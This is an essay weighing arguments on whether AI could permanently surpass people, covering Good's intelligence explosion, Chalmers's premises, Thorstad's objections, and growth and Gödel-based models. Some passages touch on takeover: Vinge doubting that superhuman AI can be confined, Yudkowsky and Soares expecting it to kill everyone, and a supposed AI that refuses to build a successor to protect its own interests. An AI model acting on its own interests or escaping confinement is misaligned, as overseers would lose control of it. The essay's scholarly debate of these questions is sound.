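# Whether AI can permanently surpass human capability

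## What it would mean for AI to surpass people permanently

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work that requires intelligence when people do it, such as proving theorems, writing programs or planning. Machines have surpassed people at particular tasks, including the board games chess and Go. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians and computer scientists have asked whether machines that matched people at every task would stay level with them, surpass them permanently, or reach a limit that no further effort could overcome.

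The idea that AI could permanently surpass human capability contains three claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next:

1. Machines reach parity, a state in which they and people are about equally capable across most intellectual tasks.
2. A gap opens, because machines go on improving and people do not keep up.
3. The gap never closes. People do not catch up later through better tools, better education or changes to their own brains, and the machines do not fall back.

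A permanent lead is one that is never lost. Very little evidence bears at once on whether AI surpasses people at a particular task, whether it matches them across most tasks, and whether its lead will last. When a program beats the world champion at Go, the win shows that the program is better than people at one game, but not that it matches them at most tasks or that it will stay ahead over the next century.

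### The choice of comparison

What "surpassing people" means depends on which people AI is compared with and what tools they have. A system could outperform a typical person at most desk work and still do worse than the best specialist in each field. It could outperform every individual specialist but not a company that employs fifty thousand of them. If it did outperform the company, that lead might last only until the company's staff had AI of their own.

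*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines two points on this scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as intelligent as a single human being, meaning that it performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with the best well-coordinated group that anyone could recruit from the whole human population, of whatever size suits the problem, including a single expert. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system at expert level in every domain, but no higher, would fall between the two points.

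Current AI systems are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Machines and people may therefore never be equal at everything at the same time. AI pulls ahead task by task, in many cases before parity, and it reaches parity under the median standard when enough of its weak areas have caught up.

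People with textbooks, computers and better methods can do more than people without them, which makes human performance "a moving target", as Genewein and colleagues put it. They note that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first inventing a superintelligence and then having it do the task. To rule this out, they compare a superintelligence with people who have only the technology and learning available in 2010. It must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with those resources. It should also be faster than they are, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. Such a group is about as large as an entire specialised research field, but Genewein and colleagues assume that it still could not build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

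Comparing AI with the experts of 2010 is a sensible way to define a level of capability, but it makes permanence almost trivial. Those experts cannot improve, so a machine that has once beaten them stays ahead of them for as long as anyone can run it, whatever living people go on to do. Permanence is a real question only when AI is compared with people who can change, above all people equipped with the AI of their own day.

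The same report describes another test that does make this comparison. Under the "human obsolescence" definition, a system counts as superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Suppose a system solves 90 out of 100 research problems by itself, and 97 when a thousand scientists work with it. The system fails the test because the scientists still add something. It would pass if it also solved 90 with their help. Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superhuman range. It could also wrongly suggest that people would have no role left, when they would still be needed to get results from the system that people find worthwhile.

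For the question of permanence, though, the obsolescence test is probably the more useful of the two. People who can use the same AI system they are competing against can always submit its answer unchanged, so the system cannot do strictly better than they do unless they slow it down or spoil its work. Their own contribution, however, can fall to zero. Even if an AI passes the test this year, people with better training or altered brains might have something to add later.

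Some researchers doubt that human performance is an adequate standard for judging AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that someone has built AGI, points out that definitions based on outperforming humans don't specify which tasks to include, how to combine the scores, or what score is high enough. Whoever makes the claim decides these things, and the result is only as general as the tasks they picked. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human performance as a natural reference point. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution happened to favour, and proposes measuring how quickly a system acquires important new skills instead. The first paper's criticism seems right, and it applies to nearly every headline about machines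 beating people. Dropping the comparison with people may well suit engineers, but the question of whether AI can surpass people requires it.

### From Turing to Vinge

The expectation that machines would overtake people soon after catching up with them is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1951) suggested in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He was by then the leading theorist of what computers can and cannot do, but he offered this as a conjecture and did not explain in detail how it would happen.

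In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

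Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage and Vinge's later account of what was new in it. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an "essential singularity" in human affairs, but he meant technical progress becoming too fast to follow, whereas Vinge thought the cause would be technology producing something smarter than human beings.

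In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished two kinds of gap that later writers often conflate. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is better in kind. Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce a strongly superhuman mind, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years of its own time might never arrive at a single human insight. A gap in speed is much easier to picture than a gap in kind, and people might more plausibly close it by using more time and more people.

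### Who holds what

Vinge clearly believed that machines would surpass people permanently. He held that creating superhuman intelligence would end the human era, and that competition would defeat any attempt to prevent it, because every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever makes it first. The main support for the claim that a gap would open between machines and people is Good's argument, discussed in its own section below.

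Others expect people to keep pace with AI or to stay in charge of it. These are separate, since an owner can direct a system far more capable than the owner is. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman systems were coming but argued, in Vinge's summary, that people could confine them or bind them with rules and then safely use what they produce. Vinge thought such confinement impractical, though he took seriously the related hope that people might become more capable by connecting themselves more closely to their computers.

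The remaining view is that machine capability has a ceiling that no amount of further effort can raise. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman comes close to this view in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that many of the recent machine-made proofs of hard theorems are correct, but argues that human creativity draws on taste, intuition and bodily experience whose workings do not appear reducible to algorithms. He also asks what procedure of gradual optimisation could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects the fundamental new ideas in AI to remain the work of people "for the foreseeable future". This is a reason to doubt that AI will match people in the coming years, but it falls well short of showing that a permanent ceiling exists.

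Even if AI eventually stopped improving, it could keep a permanent lead over people if its ceiling were higher than they could ever reach. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, but they consider hard limits somewhere above that level entirely possible.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study how people argue about AI's future. They conclude that these disagreements depend less on the machines than on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run. They identify the assumed shape of the curve of that development as one of the main points in dispute. There are few possible shapes, and simple arithmetic can distinguish them.

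### The shapes of growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. Genewein and colleagues apply this to effective compute, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times, spending on hardware by about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade if the trends were to last. Because each factor is uncertain, the product is even more uncertain.

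Exponential growth in computing does not guarantee exponential growth in capability. If each step in ability requires ten times as much computing as the one before, tenfold annual growth in computing yields one step a year, so capability grows only linearly. This is a severe case of diminishing returns, in which each improvement requires more resources than the last. Genewein and colleagues consider linear growth in capability, exponential growth and anything in between possible, even before AI begins to speed up its own development.

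Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the percentage rate rises with size. If a quantity starts at 1, growing at 10% a year, and the rate rises in proportion to the quantity, then the rate is 20% when the quantity is 2 and 40% when it is 4. The equation is dx/dt = 0.1x², which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), with t in years. The quantity reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at year ten the equation gives infinity, which is the "singularity" in the mathematical sense. With the rate held at 10%, the quantity would have reached only about 2.7 by then. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before year ten, and its practical importance depends on how far growth has gone when it does.

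An S-curve describes growth that starts out exponential and then levels off under some limit. Suppose again that a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but that its growth slows as it nears a ceiling of 1,000. On the standard S-curve, it reaches about 31 after five years, where unlimited doubling would give 32. It reaches about 506 after ten years instead of 1,024, and about 970 after fifteen instead of 32,768. In year five, ordinary measurement error would make the two curves hard to tell apart. AI could have a permanent lead over people even if its ability has a ceiling. If human ability stays at 100 on this scale, AI passes it during the seventh year and approaches ten times the human level. AI would never catch up if human ability were at 2,000.

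People extrapolating trends have made this mistake before. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, in the 1900s, used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a model for human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil conceded that every individual technology levels off, but argued that a new, steeper S-curve takes over from each old one, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially.

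Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, could move AI from one of these shapes to another. For example, the first generation of a system might take twelve months to develop, and each new generation might make research one and a half times as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next ones take eight months, then about five, then under four, and all the generations together take less than three years, however many there are. This is an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating and follows the hyperbolic pattern until some limit stops it. If each generation instead needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the speed-up, every generation takes twelve months, and growth is only exponential. If each needs twice as much work, the intervals grow to sixteen months and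 then twenty-one, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Genewein and colleagues also describe acceleration competing with rising difficulty, and they warn that the difference between the two rates, which decides the long-run outcome, is hard to measure reliably early in the process.

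## The argument that equality between people and machines would not last

The argument that parity would be brief starts from recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), six years before his better-known paper. He wrote that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

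Good tightened the reasoning in 1965 by counting machine design among the activities at which an ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated a step that Good had left implicit. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at designing machines than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. Every later machine can do the same.

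The first step of this inference has a gap, because Good compared the machine with individuals, but companies and whole research fields design advanced computers. A machine could be a better engineer than any living person and still fail to improve on a design that took ten thousand engineers. The argument works only if the machine, or many copies of it working together, outperforms the organisation that built it.

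### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers broke the argument into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails:

1. Before long, there will be AI, which he defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

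"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries, he treated the evolutionary argument as secondary. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve almost nowhere in the universe,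 and that anyone able to ask the question would still live in a place where it did. Our own existence may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

The second premise bears most directly on how long parity would last, and whether it holds depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so if one of them reached parity, it would be hard to reject the second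 premise by arguing that the method isn't extendible.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the original method needs only a small extension, enough to take AI past the most intelligent person, because later systems can then find new methods for themselves.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, AI++ arrives after 49 generations. If each generation is twice as intelligent as the last, it arrives after seven. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation ever gets more than about 21% above the starting point. AI would then keep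 improving forever without an explosion. It would still stay permanently ahead of people who had remained at the starting point, so equality could end even if the thesis is false.

Chalmers thinks a 10% gain would probably lead to a gain of more than 10% at the next step. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. He later wrote that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

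A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley showed why the thesis needs separate support by replacing Good's machine with a "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so by the same argument a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain might bring diminishing returns. Machines might well differ from teachers in this respect, but Good's reasoning alone does not establish that they do.

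The argument also assumes that a single scale of intelligence applies to both people and machines. Chalmers concedes that if the thesis holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that does not depend on general intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that improves the capacity to create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would explode only to the extent that they correlate with it. For example, scientific ability might rise with programming ability without a similar rise in the ability to make peace.

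Finally, the systems might not use their capacity to build better ones. War or a shortage of energy could halt the process, and governments could forbid it. An AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers made it reluctant, or because it concluded that a successor would harm its interests. Chalmers considers these motivational defeaters the most likely. A single AI+ that placed great value on creating better AI might be enough to overcome them, unless other AI+ systems already existed and could control it.

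If all three premises are true, a very large gap opens between machines and people. Whether it ever closes is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on Chalmers's definitions. He fixes the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems. If people caught up by adding computers to their brains, he would therefore classify them as AI+, and unmodified humans would be as far behind as before.

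### Advantages of digital systems

AI might pull ahead of people even if it never designed a better version of itself. Genewein and colleagues start from the fact that an AI is a program, which its owner can copy, pause or move to a faster computer. They list six advantages over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power:

- Input and output speed. Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
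- Internal speed. With more computing power, a system can reason faster or pursue more lines of reasoning at once.
- Memory. Current systems have memorised large parts of the internet, and working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- Independence from particular hardware. A system can move to a more powerful or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- Lossless copying. A copy contains everything the original has learned, and its owner can back it up, halt it and restart it.
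- Shared learning. Identical copies can exchange recordings of their experience, and even the raw adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.

A developer can train an AI system once and then run as many copies as the available computers allow, whereas every surgeon has to be trained separately. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing at its recent rate for another decade, then for each copy of an AI that someone can run today, they could run more copies than there are people. So even if one copy were only as capable as one person, all the AI in the world could together be far more capable than all the people.

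People would benefit from faster computers too, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI to benefit disproportionately. This seems right for memory and copying but is less clear for the quality of thought. They cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little per second. A machine that can exchange everything may not need such models and may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give AI human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough. They also note that analogue systems such as brains could in principle use less energy.

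People have long disagreed about how much speed and numbers can achieve without better ideas. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is the standard warning against relying on speed alone. Chalmers takes the other side. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He argues that such a being would be far above us even if its basic reasoning were no better than ours. The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the being works about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. Much of the project's time also went into building factories and running physical tests, which faster thinking would not speed up nearly as much.

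Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, use human evolution to show how a small change can open a large gap. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, they point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that the human brain differs mainly in being three or four times larger. It grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. They compare this with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces, on average, slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it produces slightly more. They expect AI to have similar thresholds but say nobody knows where they are.

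The comparison with chimpanzees gives some reason to think that smooth progress in AI could have abrupt effects. But it is only one case, and it concerns the step up to human level, so it is not direct evidence about higher levels. Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human intelligence only recently, it would be a surprising coincidence if that intelligence were also close to the highest level possible.

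The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports a stronger claim from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), that AI would be highly likely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, or else within months or years. On this view, AI would remain at human level only briefly. In one of Bostrom's models, AI becomes a thousand times more intelligent in just under 18 months.

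### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the further growth that Chalmers and Bostrom expect. He argues that it is extraordinary to claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that defenders of this claim need correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad expects ideas for improving AI to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies and governments spent far more on research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad compares this to fishing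 in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Replacing the people with machines doesn't help much, because the remaining ideas are harder for either to find.

This also undermines Bostrom's historical case. According to Thorstad, Bostrom assumed that AI's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, which would mean that improvements were getting easier as AI got better. But research effort was not constant, and hardware improvements were getting harder.

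Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad does not believe all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Even then, physical laws would set limits, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

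In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) gives a mathematical version of the bottleneck argument for scientific discovery. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis to test with probability β, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r is productive. Its chance of a productive pick is β + (1 − β)r. If one in ten hypotheses is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent is about 4.8 times faster. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage rises towards but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two β values.

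Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish its research in a digital setting, but 902 units in a physical setting where each test took a hundred times as long. The limit on how much intelligence can speed up research partly reflects Luuk's definition of intelligence as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The simulated agent also picks only one hypothesis at each step, whereas a thousand copies of an AI could test a thousand hypotheses at once if they had enough laboratories. However, the model shows that an AI could be far better than people at choosing experiments and still spend most of its time waiting for results.

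Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

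The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because they are measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Chalmers conceded that his argument depends on the choice of scale, and Thorstad's objection does too. This does not restore the case for an explosion, since "a thousand times more intelligent" also has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale.

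Thorstad's objection to the proportionality thesis is convincing. The comparison with Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements, and it can't show that the thesis holds for dozens of later generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so a more intelligent person isn't necessarily a better designer.

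However, his objections concern the rate of growth, not who is ahead. A gap opens whenever machines improve faster than people, even if both improve slowly. As ideas become harder to find, human progress will slow too. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that their own argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly.

### Whether human builders and human data set a limit

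In the arguments so far, human level is one point among many on a long scale. But that level may be special for AI, because people build AI and much of what it learns comes from people.

Chalmers finds it implausible that we can create intelligence only up to exactly our own level, but he does not rule it out. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued in one of the 26 commentaries that designing something more intelligent than a human being would require complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence in ways quite different from how ours arose, so their designers do not need that knowledge. This answer seems sufficient, since engineers can build a chess program that plays better than they do.

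The objection from data is harder to dismiss. A language model begins by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. If it predicted that text perfectly, it would write what people would have written, including their mistakes. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. He points out that humanity already has the library, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far."

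An AI that only imitated people could still somewhat surpass any individual, because no one person has read everything people have written or can combine what thousands of specialists know. To go beyond what people know collectively, a system needs another source of information about what works. Self-play provides one for games. A program plays against copies of itself, and it learns which moves work from who wins under the rules. Programs trained this way have surpassed the best human players at Go and chess without studying human games.

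The method also works outside games when success can be checked automatically. A model attempts a mathematical proof many times, a separate program checks every step, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. Nobody needs to know the proof beforehand. The same procedure works for computer code that must pass a test. Genewein and colleagues think that AI developers may overcome a shortage of high-quality data relatively smoothly in broadly this way, by training on data that AI systems generate as they interact with simulations and the real world.

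This reply removes the human ceiling wherever a quick and reliable check exists. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting. Nobody can score a plan for reforming a health service within seconds, and a new drug needs trials in patients. In such areas, training has to rely on human judgement, which reintroduces human limits, or on slow experiments, where Luuk's bottleneck applies. AI would therefore plausibly pull far ahead of people in mathematics and programming while staying closer to them elsewhere for a long time. The objection from data depends heavily on how far skill would carry over from the checkable areas to the rest, which is an open question.

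### What compounding implies

The three cases below illustrate what could happen if AI reaches parity with people and both continue to improve. Their numbers are invented, and they treat capability as a single quantity, which is a large simplification.

In the first case, AI improves by 30% a year and people by 10%. The ratio of AI's capability to people's grows by about 18% a year (1.3/1.1), so AI is about 5.3 times as capable as people after ten years and over 4,000 times as capable after fifty. This compounding argument depends entirely on the difference between the two rates. If AI improved by 11% a year instead, it would be only about 9% ahead after ten years, which most observers would probably still call parity.

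Whether the lead is permanent also depends on later growth rates. If people continued at 10% and AI slowed to the same rate after the first decade, AI's lead would stay at 5.3 to 1 indefinitely. If AI slowed to 5%, people would catch up after another 36 years.

The second case allows for people who use AI. Suppose tools add a fixed share c of AI's ability, A, to people's unaided ability, h. People with tools then have ability h + cA, and the ratio of AI's ability to theirs is A/(h + cA). As A outgrows h, this ratio approaches 1/c. With c = 0.2 and the growth rates of the first case, people with tools start out ahead, and AI passes them after about sixteen months. The ratio is about 2.6 after ten years and 4.2 after twenty, and it never exceeds 5.

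Using AI therefore stops the ratio of AI's capability to people's from growing without limit, but people stay behind unless the share c reaches 1. At that point they could use everything AI can do and would always be at least level with it. If AI's work instead became too complicated for people to understand or direct, c would shrink towards zero and the ratio would again grow without limit. The argument from digital advantages suggests that c will stay below 1 where speed matters, because a person who checks each result will slow the system down.

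### What chaotic progress implies

It is unrealistic to assume that capability grows by a steady percentage, because discoveries come in bursts, funding rises and collapses, and whole approaches fail. Progress may even be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the later course in detail. If machines and people both progress erratically, they are unlikely to stay exactly equal, because nothing keeps their capabilities matched. Smaller irregularities can also end parity, even if both sides improve at the same average rate.

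This is a good argument against lasting equality, but it does not show that machines would lead. Unpredictability might put AI ahead, but it might also put people ahead or reverse the order several times. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, uncertainty expands so quickly that the median prediction may not be much use for decisions. Their remark is about the pace of AI progress and gives no reason to expect either side to lead.

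The third case puts numbers on this, using random fluctuations as a stand-in for chaos. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio of AI's capability to people's, so that parity is 0 and a twofold lead is about 0.69. Let it drift upwards at an average rate m per year, with random fluctuations of volatility s. If AI's lead is now d on this scale, the chance that AI ever loses it, by falling back to parity, is

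exp(−2md/s²).

The chance of losing a lead falls exponentially with its size because AI must first lose part of the lead and then the rest, and the probabilities of these two independent events multiply. The coefficient in the exponent is the number k for which exp(−kx) stays constant on average as the logarithm x moves. The drift reduces this quantity at a rate km, the fluctuations increase it at a rate k²s²/2, and the two cancel when k = 2m/s².

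If m = 0.1 and s = 0.3, AI's relative position improves by roughly 10% in a median year, but it worsens by 18% or more in about one year in six. The table compares this case with one that has the same fluctuations but no steady advantage for either side.

| AI's current lead | Chance of ever losing it, m = 0.1 | Chance of losing it within 100 years, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 97% |
| Twofold | 21% | 82% |
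| Tenfold | 0.6% | 44% |

Without a steady advantage, AI eventually loses any lead, however large, although this may take a very long time. Even with one, AI could lose a small lead, so the lead could change hands repeatedly in the years just after parity. AI would regain it each time and eventually keep it permanently. The same reasoning would favour people if they had the steady advantage.

Chaos therefore makes a permanent lead less likely unless something pushes consistently in one direction. AI's digital advantages are the most likely source of such a push because they grow with computing power, but that growth would have to continue. AI is also more likely to lose its lead if people use AI tools. If the tools add a fifth of AI's ability to people's own, as in the second case, people draw level once AI's lead over unaided people falls to 25%. An AI twice as capable as unaided people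 then has about a 35% chance of losing its lead over people with tools, compared with 21% if people had no tools.

The formula also leaves out sudden shocks. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys most of the world's computers but leaves many people alive. The chance of at least one such disaster within a thousand years is about 63%, however far ahead the machines are.

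## Limits of logic, physics and prediction on any intelligence

AI can surpass people only if capability above the human level is possible. Logicians, philosophers and physicists have proposed several limits on what machines can do. A limit below human level would prevent AI from matching people, while one far above it would still allow AI a permanent lead. Some limits also apply to people, so they cannot keep people ahead of AI, although they can make an AI lead less useful.

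### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that covers a moderate amount of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. For any such system S, he constructed a sentence that means, in effect, "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So if S proves only true statements, it cannot prove this sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

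In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes his reasoning, which has four steps:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has fixed starting assumptions and operations, so it corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of S.
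3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions. But that makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence that Lucas could use in the same way.

The standard reply to the third step is that a person can see only that the sentence is true if S is consistent. To assert the sentence outright, the person must also know that S is consistent. If S describes all of that person's reasoning, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are machines, they have the same limitation as the machine in the argument.

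Lucas answered that people can't be inconsistent machines. In classical logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, so such a machine would assert anything, whereas people drop a contradiction when they notice it. He called human inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". But someone's beliefs could contain a hidden contradiction from which they never draw conclusions, and in some logics a contradiction does not imply everything. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (praatika, 2006), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that even eminent logicians have believed inconsistent theories. Lucas also noted that mathematicians have proved arithmetic consistent using methods from outside it. Those methods must be consistent too, though, and it is unclear how people could check all of their own reasoning from outside it.

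The physicist Roger Penrose developed another version in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. Penrose concluded that F did not capture all my reasoning. This version is more elaborate than Lucas's, but it still depends on the premise that I know my reasoning is sound, which the critics deny.

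Two more objections make the argument look weaker. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the formal system behind human arithmetic, if there is one, may be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley had already used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" to show that people face similar limits. Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that does not make them more intelligent than him.

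Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on whether people or machines are more capable overall. Lucas himself wrote that it makes the mind only "one respect better" than the machine. A machine that could not recognise one truth about its own reasoning might still be far better than people at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics.

Gödel's theorem limits one kind of self-improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues note that incompleteness restricts such a program, because some improvements may have no proof. Developers can avoid this restriction by testing a new system and keeping it if it performs better, but they lose the guarantee that each change is an improvement.

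### Complex systems and mathematical models

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, also place the limit below human level, for reasons that do not depend on Gödel. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. In outline:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
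2. The only way to engineer intelligence at that level is to emulate this system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can do this for a complex system.
5. A machine with human-level intelligence is therefore impossible.

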